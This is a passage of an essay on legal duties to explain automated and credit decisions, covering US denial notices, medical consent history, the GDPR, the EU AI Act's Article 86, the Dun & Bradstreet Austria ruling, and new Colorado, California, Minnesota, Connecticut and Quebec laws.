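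For these borrowers, a poor score seems to have been useful mainly as a warning. That supports Congress's hope that information about credit would teach people something, though they learned about their credit standing rather than how to improve it. The effect on late payments faded and was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the gain in scores largely lasted. However, Sallie Mae had not recently refused these borrowers a loan. Someone who has just been refused one may already have had that warning, and would have more use for specific advice.

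### Showing that the decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues asked whether popular explanation methods give people good grounds for overturning a decision. They count a refusal as wrong if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the facts the lender considers, is above the lender's pass mark. They proved that the methods can reveal a wrong decision somewhere among similar applicants without showing that the lender was wrong to refuse this applicant.

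Suppose a lender denies a woman credit, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved her if she had earned $100 more a year. She reasonably thinks that she and a similar applicant who earns $100 more should get the same answer. If she is right, the lender is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant, in which case it should refuse them both.

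LIME, which fits a simple model around one applicant, has a similar weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which makes little sense. If LIME's simple model fits well enough, the lender's model must be wrong about the probability of repayment for somebody like her. But such an error may not change the decision. If the lender's model puts her own chance of repaying at 60%, the true figure is 65% and the pass mark is 80%, the refusal is still correct. The researchers proved a similar limit for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are almost enough to determine the model's decision.

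The result doesn't prove that feature attribution can never help, since LIME is the only feature attribution method among the three. In a footnote, the researchers argue that one version of Shapley values would do no better because it relies on imaginary applicants who are too different from the real one. They also set aside ethical objections. If an explanation reveals that a lender counted an applicant's sex against her, she has grounds to contest the refusal whatever her chance of repaying.

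*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income, but who can't check the lender's data or compare her treatment with that of similar people. Some authors recommend contesting decisions with evidence other than explanations. The simplest such evidence is proof that the lender used incorrect data. If the same model would approve the applicant with the right data, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own model. But she needs some way to find out what the model would do. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to test a decision with changed inputs without seeing how the model works.

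Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to know whether equally good models would have disagreed about their case. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally accurate models that differed only in arbitrary technical choices, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

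The figure shows that an arbitrary choice could have changed the outcome, which is a good reason for a person to review her case. But it is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, because she already knows that her lender's model refused her. If refusing her is right, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and her lender did not use any of them.

Their remaining suggestion is to let people submit facts the model didn't use. A student whom software flags for cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay, and a self-employed applicant could show a signed contract for next year's work. The model can't take the drafts or the contract as input, so someone has to read them and judge how much they matter. Applicants may need help with this too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an argument that interpreting AI explanations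 correctly takes statistical skill and knowledge of the field, which ordinary people can't be expected to have.

### When useful reasons help people cheat

One objection to better explanations is that people could use them to game the system. A lender that tells an applicant to lower her card balances expects her to reduce her debt. She could instead pay off the cards with a loan from a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureaus. Her credit file would look better, although she would owe just as much.

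Barocas and colleagues see gaming as another case of the gap between a factor and the actions that can change it. Freiesleben and colleagues' definition of recourse distinguishes gaming from real improvement. Genuine recourse changes both the lender's decision and the applicant's chance of repaying, while gaming changes only the decision. Some behaviour falls in between, such as paying a card bill a week early, just before the bank reports the balance. This is honest and makes the applicant look safer, but it may be weak evidence of whether she will repay.

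If enough people game a factor, it stops predicting anything. The lender then has to drop it or retrain its model, and honest applicants who followed the old advice may lose out. This danger varies widely between factors. Someone who learns that late payments counted against her can do little except pay on time from now on, which is what the lender wants. An exact threshold for a self-reported figure that nobody checks is much easier to exploit.

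The objection is weaker against letting people see and correct their own data. An applicant who finds a stranger's debt in her file doesn't learn how to fake a good record. Some abuse is still possible because a credit bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, so people may dispute true entries in the hope that nobody confirms them. Better verification would address that without hiding the data from everyone else.

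Letting people test a model without limit is riskier. Barocas and colleagues warn that someone who tried enough changes might reconstruct the whole model, which worries companies that regard it as a trade secret. A lender could reduce the risk by allowing only a few tests, or by rerunning the model for applicants with the corrected facts.

Arunkumar sensibly distinguishes computer security from public benefits. Listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system could help an attacker break in. A family told only one of three reasons for a refused benefit may fix that problem, reapply, be refused again and lose months of support. The case for withholding detail is strongest when the recipient may be an attacker, could easily fake the information being checked and would do serious harm by getting through. A bank has good reason not to tell a suspected fraudster what size of transfer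 avoids its checks, but much less reason to hide from a loan applicant how much debt it thinks she has.

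## Whether having to explain changes how lenders and doctors decide

The 1976 Senate report argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". On this theory, lenders are deterred because they expect to have to explain themselves as they make a decision, even if the applicant never reads the letter.

The theory has three premises. The lender must expect that somebody might examine its reasons, the reason it states must be the one it acted on, and a bad reason must have bad consequences for it, such as a lawsuit or a scandal. If all three hold, a loan officer who dislikes lending to divorced women has to write down an illegal reason or drop his objection. If he is sure nobody will look, he can write whatever he likes. If somebody reads the denial letters but nobody compares them with the decisions, he can write "length of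 employment" and still refuse them. And if the law allowed lenders to refuse divorced women, he could state his real reason without consequences.

Deterrence also weakens quickly when the premises only partly hold. Suppose a lender gains $5 from each refusal that rests on a factor it could not defend. Reviewers examine one letter in 100 and detect the factor in one of every ten they examine. The lender is then caught, on average, for one such refusal in 1,000, so the penalty would have to exceed $5,000 to deter it. If reviewers never detect the factor, no penalty will deter the lender.

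In credit, the second premise looks weakest. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, but FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that the law sets no measure of accuracy. It adds that complicated models may give lenders more chances to hide a reason they don't want to disclose. Staff who must condense 1,500 inputs into four phrases have more room to choose their words than staff who start with 15 inputs.

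### Open bias and unequal effects

The duty to explain should work best against a lender that knowingly refuses people on a forbidden ground. It has to lie in its denial letters, and the lie is a second violation that may help to prove the first. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employment case, the US Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve an employer's stated reason may count that towards a finding of intentional discrimination.

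A lender that uses a neutral factor with unequal effects doesn't need to lie about why it refuses people. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a card, and 10% of the men and 40% of the women work in an occupation that the lender's model scores lower. If the lender refuses half the applicants in that occupation and a tenth of everyone else, it refuses 140 men and 260 women. It can give "type of occupation" as the reason to all 250 people it refused in that occupation, and every letter may be true.

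Nobody can see the gap from a single letter, and lenders often lack the data to compare groups of applicants. Card companies do not generally collect applicants' race, according to *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (Chen, 2018). Regulators have published a way to infer it, but Chen writes that it seems to overstate the disparities. Someone who found a gap would still have to ask why the lender used the factor behind it and whether a less harmful one would have worked. The lender does not have to address either question in its letters.

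Disparate impact liability covered these cases because it depended on a policy's results. Chen, who worked at the bank Capital One, says this liability is why credit models have to avoid postcodes, which correlate strongly with race. The notice rules alone would have done little to keep postcodes out, since a lender could have used them and said so in the notice.

The end of that liability under Regulation B in 2026 therefore matters to the deterrence theory. The lender in the example must still tell 250 people the truth, but doing so is now much less risky. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims that August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce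 disparate impact*.

Lenders still face some legal risk. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them to keep checking for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A lender that marked down an occupation *because* women do it would be discriminating intentionally, and its own letters might lead people to suspect it. The old rule could also return. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the change on 29 October 2026.

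Good evidence on whether the notices have reduced discrimination is hard to find. In Rouzer's press release, Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says that ECOA and Regulation B have "effectively reduced credit discrimination" since the 1970s. She offers no measurement, and according to the same release, lenders in 2023 still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score and income.

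The ban on racial discrimination in lending arrived together with the duty to give reasons, so a comparison of lending before and after 1976 would measure the effect of both. Even a proven fall in discrimination since then would not show that the denial letters caused it. Regulation B allows a narrower comparison, because businesses with revenue above $1 million must ask to get written reasons. A researcher could check whether lenders treat firms just above that line differently from firms just below it. But the duty differs only slightly between the two groups, so any effect might be too small to detect.

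### From loan officers to scorecards

The duty might also have pushed lenders to replace loan officers' judgement with scoring, because a lender can read the reasons for a refusal off a scorecard, while an officer has to reconstruct them from memory and a file. But FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) attributes the spread of scoring to its speed, consistency, objectivity and predictive power. Lenders would probably have wanted those advantages even if they had never had to explain a denial.

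Even with this duty, early scorecards could be hard to defend. In a 1980 law review article, Winnie Taylor described a real scoring system that gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had been there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those who had stayed up to about three and a half years. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Someone refused after two years at the same address could therefore have gained 12 points by moving. The lender would have had trouble justifying that to the applicant, but it did not have to explain how a factor counted, so it could give the reason as "length of residence".

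### Restraint in choosing models

There is better evidence that notices influence which models lenders build today. FinRegLab's 2026 framework, drafted with large banks in a working group convened under the OCC, reports that some lenders and some companies that sell credit scores severely limit the complexity of their models so that they can explain them. Lenders may also consider the notices when choosing individual inputs, and an input that is hard to define in plain words is at a disadvantage. This fits the remark by a creditor's officer, quoted by O'Shaughnessy, that developers consider whether they would be happy to admit using a variable.

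These are lenders' own accounts of their motives, and the framework gives no figure for how many lenders behave this way. Simpler models also cost less to run and are less prone to overfitting, which means matching old data so closely that they predict new cases badly. A bank that gives up a complex model may do so for all of these reasons.

Differences between banks and other lenders suggest that expecting scrutiny affects which models lenders choose. ECOA requires both groups to give reasons, but FinRegLab finds that banks tend to prefer models with fewer inputs, while non-bank lenders are more likely to use thousands. Banks face the most thorough supervision, so they have more reason to expect an examiner to ask about a strange input. However, this does not prove that expecting such questions leads banks to choose simpler models. Examiners also expect banks to manage the general risks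 of their models, which would favour simplicity even without denial letters.

Lenders can also meet the duty by keeping a complex model and adding a tool that works out the reasons for its decisions afterwards. Most lenders both limit the model's complexity and use such a tool to some degree. The tool does not alter the model's predictions, so using it only to fill in denial letters adds work for the compliance department without changing decisions. The duty does change who gets credit when developers use the tool to find relationships in the model that they cannot justify, and then remove them.

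That change is not always for the better. FinRegLab cites an estimate that about 12.5% of American adults had too little credit history in 2020 for the most common scoring models to score them. Machine learning may identify more of those who would repay. A lender that rejects a more accurate model because the denial letters would be awkward to write may keep refusing these people, even though it can explain its refusals very clearly.

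Writing reasons can also help a lender monitor its model, whether or not anyone outside the company reads them. Some lenders track how often each reason appears in their notices. If refusals citing recent credit inquiries suddenly doubled, the lender would know that its applicants had changed or that something had gone wrong with the model. Other lenders monitor their models in different ways, so the notices are useful for this but not essential.

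### When doctors began to tell patients they had cancer

Doctors' behaviour changed much more, though the cause is disputed. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1977 Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital in Rochester, New York. Their results, published in 1979, showed that 97% preferred to tell patients.

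The surveys covered different hospitals, and only 264 of the 699 doctors in the second survey replied. Both surveys also recorded what doctors said they preferred, which may differ from what they told patients. But these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Courts had begun to require disclosure during the same period, which may explain the change, although the timing fits only loosely. *Salgo* and *Natanson* came before Oken published his results, and nine in ten of the doctors he surveyed still preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. *Canterbury*, in 1972, came between the two surveys. These cases were about the risks of treatment, but a surgeon would find it hard to explain the risks of removing a tumour without telling the patient about it.

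The reasonable-doctor standard in *Natanson* could not easily have started the change toward telling patients their diagnosis. If nine in ten doctors withhold a diagnosis, a court that asks what a reasonable doctor would disclose will probably excuse any one of them for withholding it. Once most doctors disclose, the same standard makes silence risky for the rest, because courts can hold them to the profession's new norm. *Canterbury* gave courts a way to condemn a custom that all doctors shared, but many states never followed it.

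Menon and colleagues give much of the credit to patients. They say social movements, including the feminist self-help movement, led doctors to look for ways to share decisions, and the court cases formalised a cultural change already under way. Treatment had also changed. Doctors with little to offer could tell themselves that the truth would only cause distress, but doctors proposing months of chemotherapy had to give patients a reason.

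Novack's team also asked doctors what had shaped their policy. Like Oken's doctors, they most often named clinical experience, but they put more emphasis on their training. This suggests that professional norms mattered more than law, but it is weak evidence because people may not know what influenced their decisions, as Nisbett and Wilson found with shoppers choosing stockings. Both groups of doctors credited clinical experience, even though the first group's policy was to keep quiet and the second's, 16 years later, was to tell patients. Two surveys also cannot separate the effects of law, culture and better treatment when all three were changing at the same time.

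Norms have an advantage over law as a source of discipline. Menon and colleagues describe how senior doctors correct trainees' conversations with patients case by case, and how doctors who seem not to respect patients can lose standing among their colleagues. A colleague in the room hears the explanation and knows enough medicine to judge it, so the first two premises are much easier to satisfy than with a denial letter. Menon and colleagues also point out that computer scientists have no equivalent professional self-regulation. Someone would have to build it through universities and employers.

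### Whether the legal standard changes anything

The best-known test of the two American consent standards, *Geographic Variation in Informed Consent Law* (2007) by David Studdert and colleagues, examined 714 jury verdicts in consent cases from 25 states between 1985 and 2002. Patients won 27% of the cases in states with the reasonable-patient standard and 17% in states with the reasonable-doctor standard. Patients won other kinds of malpractice case at almost the same rate in both groups of states, so juries in the first group were not simply more generous to patients.

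The legal standard therefore seems to affect who wins in court, but this does not show that doctors in those states tell their patients more. Most disputes never reach a jury, and lawyers choose cases partly by the standard they will have to meet. Doctors who do not know which standard their state applies cannot be guided by it. And since only patients who suffer the undisclosed harm can sue, a doctor who says too little about a rare risk will seldom be sued.

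### The case that the duty produces paperwork

Menon and colleagues report a common objection that documenting consent creates more paperwork and changes little about practice. A stronger version holds that the paperwork displaces more useful work. The minutes a surgeon spends getting a patient's initials on each page are not available for the patient's questions. Lenders, similarly, pay people to group inputs, write reason codes and check the wording of letters.

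FinRegLab's 2023 analysis of credit models, which drew on experiments with Stanford researchers, supports the stronger version. It compared ways of reducing gaps between demographic groups. The traditional way is to find the inputs that contribute most to a gap and then remove or adjust them, which requires the lender to explain its model first. Automated methods that generated many alternative models produced options with smaller gaps and greater accuracy than the traditional way, and didn't require the lender to first explain how any model worked. To reduce discrimination, a lender might achieve more by searching for a fairer model than by improving its explanation of the one it has.

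But a lender needs a reason to look for fairer models. Disparate impact liability gave lenders one, because they could not defend a harmful policy if a less harmful one would reasonably have met the same business need. Even then, FinRegLab found, it was unsettled how far, if at all, lenders had to look. A lender that dropped its denial letters today would save money, but ECOA, as the CFPB now reads it, would not require the lender to spend the savings on fairness. It is also unclear whether surgeons with shorter forms would talk to their patients for longer.

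Some of the paperwork can also reveal mistakes. Chen argues that lenders who can explain their decisions are better able to find errors in their data. The CFPB's scrutiny clearly led the car lenders it examined to check the reasons they gave. It is much harder to establish whether the scrutiny changed which borrowers they refused, because that would require knowing what they would have decided without it.

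## The duties to explain automated decisions now in law

An American lender that uses a model to refuse a loan must give its reasons, but an employer or landlord that uses the same kind of model to reject someone has usually had to say much less. Legislators in Europe and North America have started to close that gap. Most of their laws, like the credit rules, require an explanation after the decision. Several also require notice beforehand, as medical consent law does, though few let the person refuse an automated decision.

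### Europe's data protection regulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers most organisations that handle personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

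Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

The GDPR's duty to explain comes from Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, along with their own data, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. The GDPR therefore combines explanation beforehand, as in medical consent law, with explanation afterwards, as in credit law. It is weaker than American credit law because people have to ask for the later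 explanation, while a refused card applicant gets a letter that either states the reasons or tells her how to request them.

Many companies base decisions on scores they buy from other companies. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The scoring company must then explain the score.

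### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes how hard it was for her to find out why.

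The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. It had told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this explanation was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, but the company gave her no more information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused her request to do so because it thought the company had already done its duty.

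CK then sued over the city's refusal, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included the data the company had used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

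The Vienna judges had a strong reason to want an explanation that CK could check. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The judges reasoned that if people could not verify an explanation, a company could give a wrong one.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Because of the word "actually", the explanation had to be faithful to the real assessment. If that assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to her, the company had to explain the difference. The court also held that complicated processing does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CFPB took the same view in a 2022 circular that it has since withdrawn,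 whereas courts throughout the EU must follow this judgment.

The judges did not accept the expert's formula as an explanation. Most people would not understand a complex formula or a description of every step. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

A company that followed the Court's suggestion would have to reveal the direction and rough size of a factor's effect. That is more than an American lender has to provide, since the lender does not have to say how a factor counted.

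How much this would help CK depends on which data mattered. If she would have passed at a different address, she could check whether the company had the right one. If she would have passed had she been ten years older, she could only wait. If she would have passed as a man, she would have a good reason to contest the refusal, whatever her chance of paying the bill. But as Freiesleben and colleagues showed, finding a change that would have reversed the refusal does not usually prove that the refusal was wrong. The Court's suggestion is therefore more useful for spotting bad data or discrimination than for disputing a company's judgement of risk.

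### Trade secrets

The Court treated secrecy as a question to decide case by case. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow it.

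This separates understanding an explanation from verifying it. CK receives a short explanation she can follow, and an official with access to the formula can check whether it is true. In principle this division is sensible, since few people could check a scoring formula even if they had one. But it depends heavily on the official. Vienna's enforcement officials accepted Dun & Bradstreet's explanation even though the score the company had given CK contradicted the refusal. The dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and more than five years passed between the federal court's ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg.

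American credit law largely avoids the conflict with trade secrecy by requiring less explanation. Regulation B has no exception for trade secrets, so a lender must name its principal reasons for denying credit even if it would rather hide them. However, it need not say how a factor counted, so a competitor who collected thousands of its denial letters would learn which factors it uses but not how much each one weighs. Under the European approach, each explanation could reveal a little more about the model, so the scoring company has a better argument for secrecy.

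California's new privacy rules favour companies even more. A business may leave trade secrets out of both the notice it gives beforehand and the explanation it gives afterwards, and it initially decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. A person who receives a vague answer will find it hard to tell whether the business is protecting a valuable formula or has made little effort to explain.

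### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), someone affected by a decision can ask the deployer, the organisation that used the AI system, what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, which covers areas such as hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

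Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply to decisions that are only partly automated. If a loan officer reads an AI system's score and then refuses the loan, Article 86 could apply even though Article 22 of the GDPR might not. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer groups, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be a good standard, but Article 86 requires only "clear and meaningful explanations".

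It is hard to tell whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, moving the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems on the list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets no special date for it, so formally it has applied since August.

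Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A bank asked for an explanation today could reply that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already in force. The bank seems to have the better argument, because under the postponed rules some systems on the list do not count as high-risk, so the list alone cannot determine which systems Article 86 covers.

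Older systems may stay outside the right for much longer. Most of the amended Act does not apply to operators of a high-risk system that went on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The lawmakers explained that this exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A bank could apparently start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 and owe no explanation under Article 86, if the first copy was sold in 2026 and the design had not changed since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

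Enforcement may also be slow to develop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a handful of countries had given the European Commission a contact for AI supervision, though each should have designated an authority by August 2025.

A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. This is largely true of fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The new right matters most when a person makes the final decision with an AI system's help. For now, it follows the credit model, since the explanation comes after the decision. A separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them has been postponed to December 2027.

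### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 it adopted a narrower one, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed disclosures to consumers.

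The new act applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's access to, eligibility for or terms of something important. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the areas covered as education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The act excludes some general tools, such as calculators and antivirus software.

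Colorado's law combines the two older models, credit denial notices and medical consent, more clearly than Europe's does. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the company must give the person a clear and conspicuous notice before using the software, with instructions for getting more information. If the outcome is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for more information and for "meaningful human review". People can also have incorrect data corrected. The advance notice does not give them the right to refuse that a patient has, so if they dislike the software, their only option may be to apply elsewhere.

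The 30-day deadline and the automatic notice are close to the credit rules, but the required content may not be. Under the 2024 law, a company would have had to disclose its "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision, a phrase familiar from Regulation B. The new act, as 葉 describes it, requires a description of the decision and of the software's role. A landlord could describe both by writing that it had declined a tenant after considering a screening score, without saying what lowered the score.

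Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised a related concern when Colorado asked for comments. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argues that people who want a human review first need to know the grounds for the decision and be able to investigate possible errors in them. Thornhill wanted companies to give reasons specific to the decision and to keep records of what the human reviewer considered. Such records would be useful because, without them, it would be difficult to tell a reviewer who read the file from one who only looked at the same score again and agreed with it.

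Colorado's Department of Law has since adopted rules that specify when a company can decline a request for human review and extend the act to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The extension could matter a good deal to borrowers in default, because Regulation B does not count a lender's action on an account in default as an adverse action. Colorado's act might require an explanation when software leads a lender to refuse such a borrower more time to pay, even though federal credit law does not.

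Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. He asked for at least twelve more months. The department had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber complained was undefined and would not bind the attorney general later. Consumers also have reason to worry about this statement, since a company that carelessly sends vague explanations may conclude that nobody will pursue it.

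People cannot sue under the act themselves, whereas Terry Fischl and Sara Higgins could each take a lender to court over a single letter. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. A landlord who failed to explain a rejection could send a proper explanation after being caught, but by then the applicant would probably have found somewhere else to live.

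### California, Minnesota, Connecticut and Quebec

Four other North American laws give people rights over automated decisions, mostly as part of general privacy law.

| Law | What triggers it | What the person can learn | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated decision rules, from January 2027 | Software replaces, or almost replaces, human judgement in an important decision | Beforehand, why and how the business uses it; on request, the logic and the outcome for that person | The person can opt out, with exceptions |
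| Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, since July 2025 | Profiling that contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The reason for the result, the data used and, if feasible, what would have changed it | Re-evaluation if the data was wrong |
| Connecticut's amended privacy act, since July 2026 | Profiling that contributes to an automated decision with such effects | If feasible, the reason for the result and the data used | Correction and re-evaluation, for housing decisions |
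| Quebec's private-sector privacy act, as amended, since September 2023 | A decision based exclusively on automated processing | That the decision was automated; on request, the data, the reasons and the principal factors | A chance to put a case to an employee who can review it |

California's rules are the closest to informed consent because people can sometimes say no. A business must notify people before it uses the software and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision, and there are further exceptions for some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work. In those cases California's law is more like the GDPR, in that people get notice first and may be able to challenge the decision later.

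*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that many automated systems may also fall outside California's rules, including the opt-out, because the underlying privacy law does not cover them. The law exempts personal information governed by the federal financial privacy statute, for example, and that information includes much of what a bank knows about its borrowers.

Minnesota's right is unusual because it explicitly includes recourse. If feasible, a company must tell people what they could have done to get a different decision and what they might do in future. American credit applicants have no right to such advice. A company that made a serious effort to give it would face the difficulties that Barocas and colleagues described. A company with a complex model could also easily use the words "if feasible" as an excuse not to give it.

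Few of the people who would benefit most from Minnesota's right to an explanation can use it, because the act does not protect people as workers or job applicants and largely exempts banks and insurers. Connecticut's similar right, unlike Minnesota's, does not include advice about what to change to get a different decision.

Quebec's law resembles the credit model most closely. Companies must tell people that a decision was fully automated when they announce it, if not before. The person can then ask for the reasons and "principal factors" behind the decision. Unlike an American credit applicant, they can also present their case to someone who can review it.

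### When a manager makes the final decision

Whether a person gets an explanation often depends on how much a human took part in the decision. The table shows which laws would probably apply if an employer used software to score job applicants, assuming that Article 86 is in effect and the employer is covered.

| How the employer uses the score | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado | California | Quebec |
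|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager approves whatever it recommends | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A manager weighs it against an interview and often disagrees | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No | No |

An employer can move from the first row to the third by giving a manager real authority and enough time to use it, which may be exactly what legislators want. But the employer might instead have a manager look at each file for ten seconds and call this careful human judgement, and the rejected applicant could not easily prove otherwise.

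Colorado's drafters had to decide how much software must influence a decision before the law applies. Software materially influences a decision if its effect is more than trivial, which can include ranking or scoring people or recommending an outcome. 葉 reports that the attorney general's office first sought comment on a lower and a higher version of the test, and that the Chamber later asked it to narrow a presumption that software had influenced the decision. A low threshold covers nearly every company that looks at a score and would produce many notices about software that made little difference, while a high one gives companies a reason to say that a human was in charge.

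American credit law has never needed this test, because lenders must give reasons regardless of how they decide. This rule is simpler and gives lenders no incentive to pretend that a human made the decision.

### Evidence of compliance

Colorado's and California's duties have not started, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe and colleagues tested how insurers respond to requests under the GDPR right. Volunteers asked their insurers, 26 companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, how their own premiums were set. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the answers.

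Some insurers may have believed they had to explain very little, since it is debatable whether Article 22 covers setting a premium. Dexe and colleagues also found that differences between translations of the GDPR could lead to different readings of the duty. The Court of Justice faced that problem in CK's case. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch version and "important" in the Polish one, while the English "meaningful" can suggest that it is both valuable and easy to understand. The judges decided that these senses complement each other, so an insurer can no longer choose the least demanding one. The study predates the judgment, and repeating it now would show whether the answers have improved.

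If companies can decide for themselves whether a disclosure law covers them, few may disclose anything, as New York City's law on hiring tools shows. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

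The other employers may have been complying with the law. The city's rules apply only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and an employer can lawfully publish nothing if it thinks its tool does neither. The researchers could not tell these employers from those that ignored the law, and job applicants cannot either.

The city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found only one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies for a report published in December 2025 and found at least 17 potential cases. The tools were the same, so the difference probably reflects how closely each team looked.

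Even a company that wants to comply may lack technical tools that produce what the law requires. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations that such tools had produced for a credit decision, then questioned and interviewed them about the GDPR's requirements. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study tested experts rather than refused applicants, but lay people would be unlikely to find the same material easier.

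Some of these failures also occur in credit denials. Federal Reserve examiners keep finding late and incomplete notices, and New York's missing notices are a more extreme case of the same problem. CK learned as little from "equal weighting" as a refused borrower learns from "outside of risk tolerance". Dun & Bradstreet's account of her credit contradicted the refusal, which resembles the case of the car lenders that had not checked their stated reasons.

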